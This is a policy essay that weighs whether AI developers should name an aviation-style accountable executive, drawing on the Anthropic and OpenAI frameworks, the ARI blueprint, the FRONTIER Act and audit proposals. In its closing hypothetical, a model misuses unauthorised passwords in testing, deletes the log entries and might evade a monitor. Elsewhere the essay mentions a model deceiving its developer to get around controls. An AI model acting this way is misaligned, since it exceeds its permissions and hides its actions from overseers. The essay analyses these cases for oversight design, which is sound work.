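| Acceptance by a regulator | Yes in Europe; in the United States, part of checks on the SMS | None | None |
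| Audit of the role | Regulator's inspections | Outside review of procedures about once a year | Company's own yearly assessment of its framework |
| Personal consequences | Warnings in some countries; prosecution under general criminal law | None in the policy | None in the framework |

OpenAI's chief executive would probably meet more of these tests than Anthropic's officer, at least when deciding personally, but that does not show that OpenAI's arrangement is safer. Anthropic requires two people to agree, which may catch mistakes that one would miss, and it gives a safety official an approval role that OpenAI's advisers lack. Without evidence from aviation that one accountable person works better than shared control, a developer that shares control has not necessarily chosen the worse arrangement.

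The limited scope of outside checks is harder to defend. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to assess whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. A reviewer could confirm that the chief executive and the officer had signed a Risk Report without asking whether they had understood it. On EASA's scale, this is closer to checking whether a process is "operating" than whether it is "effective".

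Checks on procedure can still reveal real faults. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance. An outside reviewer might have agreed, but at that point the public had only the company's own assessment.

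Anthropic also lets staff report, anonymously if they wish, that the officer has broken the policy. At least one of the people who can receive reports must be an executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, a board member must be among the recipients. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its framework and promises to investigate, but the framework itself does not set out a separate route for complaints about the chief executive.

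In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for much deeper outside audits that would cover how companies make safety decisions as well as how their models behave. Auditors would see governance records and interview staff, as aviation inspectors can. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice in AI, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

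An auditor would also need a standard for judging an executive's decision to accept a risk. Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had explicitly set the total risk it would tolerate. For comparison, they cite the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft design, which is less than one per billion flight hours. OpenAI's 2026 document defines severe harm as including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but does not give the highest probability of such an incident that the company would accept. OpenAI's chief executive can therefore accept a remaining risk without exceeding any published limit.

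If a developer breaks the rules, the penalties fall mainly on the company. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European maximum could hurt even a very large developer. However, neither law requires a regulator to decide whether a particular executive should have known about the danger and stopped the release.

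## Would a comparable named executive suit AI developers?

An AI developer could already name an accountable executive, but the appointment would mean less than at an airline, where a regulator inspects the company and can withdraw its certificate. Several groups have still proposed that developers name someone responsible for safety, and others want developers to adopt other aviation practices.

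### Who has proposed what

The clearest proposal for a named executive is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The law would require each large developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing its safety framework. It would cover companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold only the largest training runs reach. Federal examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets minimum standards.

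ARI doesn't specify how much power the officer needs. In its fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI, ARI gives the job to a newly appointed Chief Safety Officer, who is also the regulator's single point of contact. When federal testers find that a model is better at hacking than the company thought, the examiners send the officer a letter, and the company has seven days to respond with a plan. The story leaves out where the officer gets the engineers and computing power for the extra tests.

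Members of both parties introduced a broader bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require a developer to hire an outside auditor every year if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The auditor would have to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who implement its framework. An auditor could therefore report that the responsible executive has no budget, but the bill sets no minimum budget. The lead auditor would have to sign the audit to certify its results, but the bill's sections on audits and reporting don't require such a signature from the developer's chief executive.

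*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, instead takes as its model a 2002 US financial law that makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. It argues that AI companies report on their own safety tests without outside verification, and that nobody is personally liable for misrepresenting the results.

Other writers borrow aviation's methods. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recommend the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, an Oxford paper, draws four lessons from voluntary safety measures in aviation and four from nuclear power, and makes recommendations to industry groups and national regulators.

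An American airline's accountable executive must control money, staff and operations, but neither ARI's blueprint nor the House bill would require that of the named person.

### Head of the business or safety officer?

An accountable manager runs the business and is not an independent check on it. People who want a named AI executive sometimes seem to mean a safety officer who can stop a release, which is a separate role that addresses different failures.

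Suppose a developer's testers want another month of testing, and the chief executive would happily wait. But the testers answer to the head of research, the engineers they need work for the head of product, and the sales team sets the launch date, so the request goes unanswered. An accountable executive solves this problem because one person can order the delay and fund it.

Naming the chief executive as the accountable executive changes very little if that person has read the test results and wants to launch anyway. A company in that position needs somebody who can block the launch, such as a safety officer with a veto, a board or a regulator.

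An officer who can veto a launch may still be unable to assign any engineers to fix the model. The officer also needs protection from dismissal, because otherwise the chief executive can get around the veto by replacing the officer.

A lawmaker could require both roles. Anthropic already comes close, because its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve risk assessments. But each might treat the other's signature as the real safeguard. A rule could reduce this danger by stating that the officer's approval does not relieve the chief executive of any duty.

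ARI's Chief Safety Officer fits neither description well. The blueprint gives the officer no budget or veto, and in the story the company stops using its model internally because the company's published framework requires it.

### Does anyone answer for a shared decision?

One argument for an accountable AI executive is that many people shape a release. Testers measure what the model can do, a security team protects it, a committee makes a recommendation and a product team picks the date. If someone later uses the model to attack a hospital's network, each group may be able to show that it did its own job. Naming one executive gives a regulator someone to question about the whole decision.

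AI developers already have someone in charge, but that person's power to decide doesn't include a duty to stay informed about safety. OpenAI's framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee. A chief executive who never asked for the test results can truthfully say that a committee handled them. Under an aviation-style rule, giving that answer would mean admitting a breach of duty.

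The accounting law offers some evidence that a personal duty changes behaviour. The Regulatory Review's *Strengthening Accountability for Aviation Safety* (2019) reports that chief executives who knowingly sign false accounts face up to $5 million in fines and 20 years in prison. In a 2006 survey, 68% of auditors thought the certification requirement had improved the integrity of financial reporting. One auditor recalled that people used to find it very easy to say "I wasn't involved in that". A survey of company directors also suggested that chief executives had become more diligent.

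These are opinions about accounts, which auditors can compare with detailed accounting rules. The threat also applies only to executives who knowingly sign something false, so an executive who sincerely but wrongly believes that a model is safe would have little to fear from a similar law. Certification would therefore work better for statements of fact, such as "we ran these tests and have disclosed every result", than for a general promise of safety.

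Corporate Compliance Insights' *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability* reports that British financial regulators consulted on whether AI needed its own named responsibility under the regime that makes senior managers at financial firms personally accountable. The feedback was against creating one. This supports giving the duty to people who already run the business instead of creating a new post, but AI developers, unlike British banks, have no such regime to rely on.

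### Who controls the computing power?

Aviation's tests for an accountable manager cover authority over money, staff and operations. A rule for AI would need to add computing power, because a developer with enough money may still be unable to buy more in time. The monitoring that OpenAI planned after its models attacked Hugging Face would use about a fifth of the company's computing power. A head of safety can recommend using that much but can't take it from the team training the next model. Whoever answers for safety therefore needs authority over that team, hiring and release dates.

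The objection is that the named executive also has the strongest reason to release a model. Airline chiefs face the same conflict, but a developer's chief executive may believe that a two-month delay will lose the market to a competitor, or that a less careful company will release something similar anyway. An executive with those beliefs could have all the control the rule requires and still use it to launch.

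Giving the duty to somebody without commercial responsibilities would not remove the conflict, since the chief executive would still control the machines. Under the rule, though, a chief executive who accepts a risk to keep up with a competitor would have to record that trade-off, knowing that an auditor will read it. That might deter the worst decisions, but only if there is an auditor who understands the subject.

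The test is harder to apply if a parent company allocates the computing power, as could happen at a developer inside a larger technology group. The developer's chief executive may then have to ask the parent for it. In that case, a lawmaker would have to choose between naming someone at the parent and requiring a guaranteed reserve for safety work.

### Is the rule really cheap?

Naming an executive costs almost nothing, which is part of the idea's appeal, but a rule that required only a name would probably have little value. Checking the executive costs more. In ARI's story, a standing team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works inside each developer, and Unicorn AI is the twelfth company the law covers. That makes 120 to 144 examiners, not counting the specialists who test the models. The agency would still be small, but it would compete for staff with the companies it examines, so ARI wants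 it to have its own funding and hiring powers.

AI developers have no certificate to lose. The House bill would partly substitute for one by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current registration. But a company would get its registration by filing a statement and paying a fee, without the government judging whether it was fit to hold one.

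The bill's fines are more serious and could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continues. For a company at the bottom of the bill's highest tier, with $5 billion of revenue over three years, a year of maximum fines for one violation would equal about a fifth of annual revenue. The share would be far smaller for a much larger developer.

The government could also stop a model in an emergency. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and for renewable 90-day periods after a full finding. Wilful breaches would be criminal. ARI would give senior officials a similar power, but an order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

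According to ARI, the Trump administration already regularly prevents model releases, on criteria it has not specified. So the United States has the power to stop a model, but it has no settled way to use that power when a company is poorly managed and its latest model poses no emergency. An aviation regulator can respond to poor management with a finding, a deadline and then a limit on operations, which gives an accountable manager a reason to act early.

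The shortage of standards is harder to answer. Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules and found that most of the measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions it depends on do not exist yet. Even the safety case, which other industries have used for decades, has little empirical evidence behind it. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and the criticism that a safety case can create false confidence, but they note that most practitioners consider the method effective.

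*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* replies that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power all set standards before their safety science was mature, and that pressure from the standards helped produce the science. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to wait for agreement, but it is less reassuring about the first few years, when an auditor might approve a model because it passed a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing.

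ARI distinguishes between examining whether a developer followed its own framework and examining whether the framework is good enough. An executive could answer for the first immediately, because the company has already written the standard. The second needs a benchmark, and the House bill's is very broad. It requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether they do.

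### Acting before a catastrophe

Aviation regulators built many of their rules on accident investigations. An executive at an AI developer can't learn much from past accidents, because AI developers have had few serious ones and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did.

But an SMS also uses warnings, and AI developers have plenty of those. A testing team can run a model through thousands of situations in an afternoon, whereas an airline must wait for its pilots to notice something. The House bill would add reports from real use. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control over a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

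Evidence from other industries that small failures predict large ones is weak. Lessons about AI may also go out of date sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds. An accountable AI executive would need to review safety far more often than quarterly board meetings allow.

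A related objection is that punishment comes too late. If a model helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, prosecuting the chief executive will not undo the harm, and the threat of prosecution may not deter an executive who thinks the chance of such a release is tiny. This objection is decisive against a rule that applies only after people die, but it is weaker against duties that a regulator can enforce beforehand, such as reading the test results, holding the reviews and telling the truth about both.

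Company liability has the same timing problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026) proposes a model law under which a developer would pay for all catastrophic harm its model causes. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own. This would give shareholders a reason to care about safety without requiring officials to judge an executive's decisions. But payment would come after the harm, and the damage might exceed what the company owns. Lawmakers could adopt both company liability and a duty on the executive, since the duty doesn't reduce what the company owes.

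A named executive might partly fill a gap in criminal law. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that, under English law, prosecutors look for a senior manager who committed the act while using the authority of the post. When an AI agent does the damage, there may be no such person, and an AI has no guilty mind. A signed release decision would at least identify a senior manager who acted, but prosecutors would still have to prove what that manager knew, as they did after the crashes in Europe.

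### Scapegoats and silence

A named person is easy to blame. The risk of scapegoating is greatest if the law names a safety officer who has no budget, because the company can dismiss the officer after a failure and change nothing else. A chief executive is harder to dismiss and more likely to have made the decisions that mattered. The scapegoat objection therefore applies more strongly to ARI's version of the role than to aviation's.

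Naming an accountable executive could discourage candour at AI developers, as it could in aviation. If a bad test result could end the chief executive's career, testers may soften their conclusions, and the chief executive may prefer to hear them by telephone so that there is no written record.

In aviation, some reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, a pilot describes reporting a mistake to NASA's confidential system. The system protected the pilot's identity, and prompt filing brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. The pilot wrote the article in response to the Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, which is framed mainly around security incidents at AI companies.

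Immunity of this kind suits a tester who misconfigured an experiment, but not an executive who released a model after reading a warning, because that release was deliberate. ARI draws a sensible line in its rules on reporting how far a developer has automated its research. Developers would face a penalty for knowingly false statements, but not for a truthful disclosure alone.

The FAA's rule also requires a company that holds both the design and production approvals for an aircraft to send the agency a summary of its confidential employee reports every six months. If AI developers had a similar duty, a regulator could ask why a company with 3,000 employees had received no reports in six months. The executive would also have less reason to avoid hearing warnings, knowing that the regulator would see a summary of them.

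### A release decision under 14 CFR 5.25

An imaginary developer plans to release an AI agent for office work in 12 days. Its testers have given the model 2,000 simulated jobs, each containing a password that the model has no permission to use. The model used the password in 14 jobs, and in three of those it then deleted the log entry that recorded the use. None of these results crosses a threshold in the company's published framework, so nothing blocks the release automatically.

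The head of safety estimates that customers would give the model about 10 million jobs a day, and that perhaps one in 1,000 would offer a similar temptation. At the rate seen in testing, the model would misuse a password about 70 times a day. A new monitoring system should catch nine out of ten cases, leaving about seven a day. Finishing it would take five weeks, 40 engineers from the product team and 8% of the company's computing power, which the head of research has reserved for the next model. The head of product expects the delay to cost $150 million in sales.

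The American tests show who should decide:

| Test in 14 CFR 5.25, adapted | Chief executive | Head of safety | Head of product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final authority over operations | Yes, under the board | No, gives advice | Sets the launch date, but the chief executive can change it |
| Controls money and computing power | Yes | Own team's share | Own team's share |
| Controls staff | Yes | Own team | Own team, including the 40 engineers |
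| Retains ultimate responsibility for safety | Yes, if a law assigned it | No | No |

Only the chief executive qualifies, because the role requires control over both engineers and computers. The head of safety understands the problem best but can't reassign either, and the head of product can lend engineers but not computers.

The aviation rule would require the chief executive to sign the company's safety policy, but not this release. If the company's manual allowed the head of product to accept "medium" risks, that person could rate the launch medium and approve it. Airlines need this flexibility because no executive can approve every flight. But a developer makes only a few major releases a year, so a lawmaker could reasonably require the chief executive to sign each one.

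Before introducing the monitoring system, the company would have to judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. A safety case would be a good format for that judgement. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the argument and somebody else reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker. The burden of proof falls on the people who say the system is safe. Here, the reviewer might ask why the head of safety assumed one temptation in 1,000 jobs. The reviewer might also ask whether a model that deletes log entries could hide from the monitor too, since that could undermine the whole estimate.

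Suppose the chief executive postpones the launch and assigns the engineers and machines. An auditor who arrived six months later could inspect:

- the original test results, including the three deleted log entries
- each draft of the risk estimate, to see whether the figure of 70 fell after the head of product objected
- usage records showing whether the safety team received the full 8% of computing power or only 3%
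- the monitor's performance since the launch, and what the chief executive did if it caught fewer cases than expected
- confidential reports from the testers, and interviews with them

The auditor should find most of this on file, because the aviation rule requires companies to keep records of each risk assessment for as long as the control remains relevant, and records of later checks for at least five years. Brundage and colleagues would also give AI auditors access to information on how a company allocates its computing power.

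Other parts of the aviation rule don't work without a licensing regulator. The rule's four tests all refer to operations under a certificate or letter of authorization, and the developer has neither. A law would have to define which operations it covers. It should probably include internal use as well as release, since the model could misuse passwords on the developer's own network before it is released.

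Nobody outside the company would have set a limit on the risk either. An airline also defines its own process for deciding which risks are acceptable, but its aircraft must meet detailed technical rules. The AI developer's chief executive would have to decide alone whether seven misused passwords a day is tolerable. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set such limits through a democratic process, and that until they do, developers should at least state their own.

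If the chief executive had launched on the original date, the government could have done little under the House bill. An emergency order requires an imminent risk of an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, and seven or even 70 misused passwords a day would be unlikely to qualify. The bill also exempts deception during a designed evaluation from incident reporting, so the company could have kept the three deleted log entries to itself. A developer in the bill's highest tier would have to retain a licensed assessor that reports at least every six months and recommends corrections. That assessor might have objected to the launch, but possibly only after it had happened.

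### Choices for a lawmaker

A legislature that wanted an accountable AI executive would have to settle several questions that aviation regulators settled long ago:

| Choice | Lighter rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the post | Any senior officer | The chief executive, or someone with equal control of money, staff and computing power |
| Which decisions count | Public releases | Training and internal use as well |
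| What the executive signs | A safety policy | The policy and a statement before each major release |
| Who accepts the executive | Nobody, the company files a name | A regulator, which can refuse |
| Who checks the work | An auditor the developer chooses | Government examiners, or an auditor the government assigns |
| Personal penalties | None | Penalties for knowingly false statements or neglected reviews |

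Which post the law names matters most, because that decides which problem the rule addresses. A law that names the chief executive should also say whether the role can pass to a deputy, as OpenAI's framework allows. Aviation's compromise of letting deputies decide while holding the chief executive accountable for choosing them would work here too. If lawmakers also worry that a chief executive will ignore warnings, they need a separate officer with a veto or a regulator with the power to delay a release.

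In a statement before each release, the executive could certify that the company had run the tests in its framework, that the decision-makers had seen every result, and that named reviewers had raised particular objections. Auditors can already check these claims. The executive would also have to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable, but regulators could delay penalties for poor explanations until they have standards for judging them.

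Letting developers choose their auditors is the simplest arrangement to set up, but also the easiest to abuse. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises current proposals for allowing it. ARI would start with government examiners and admit private auditors later if enough competent ones appear. Developers would pay auditors through a fund that the regulator administers, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules would matter to the executive's role too, because an auditor who fears losing a client is unlikely to report that the client's chief executive doesn't read the safety reports.

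Lawmakers must also decide how far the federal rule should displace state ones. The House bill would stop states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Whether a state could still require a named executive might depend on how a court classified the requirement. ARI's proposal would leave states free to demand more than the federal minimum, so one of them could try the stricter version first. The proposed federal regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with a review of each function beforehand. That review would be a good way to evaluate the accountable executive requirement if regulators recorded from the start how much each executive controlled and how often that person delayed a release.
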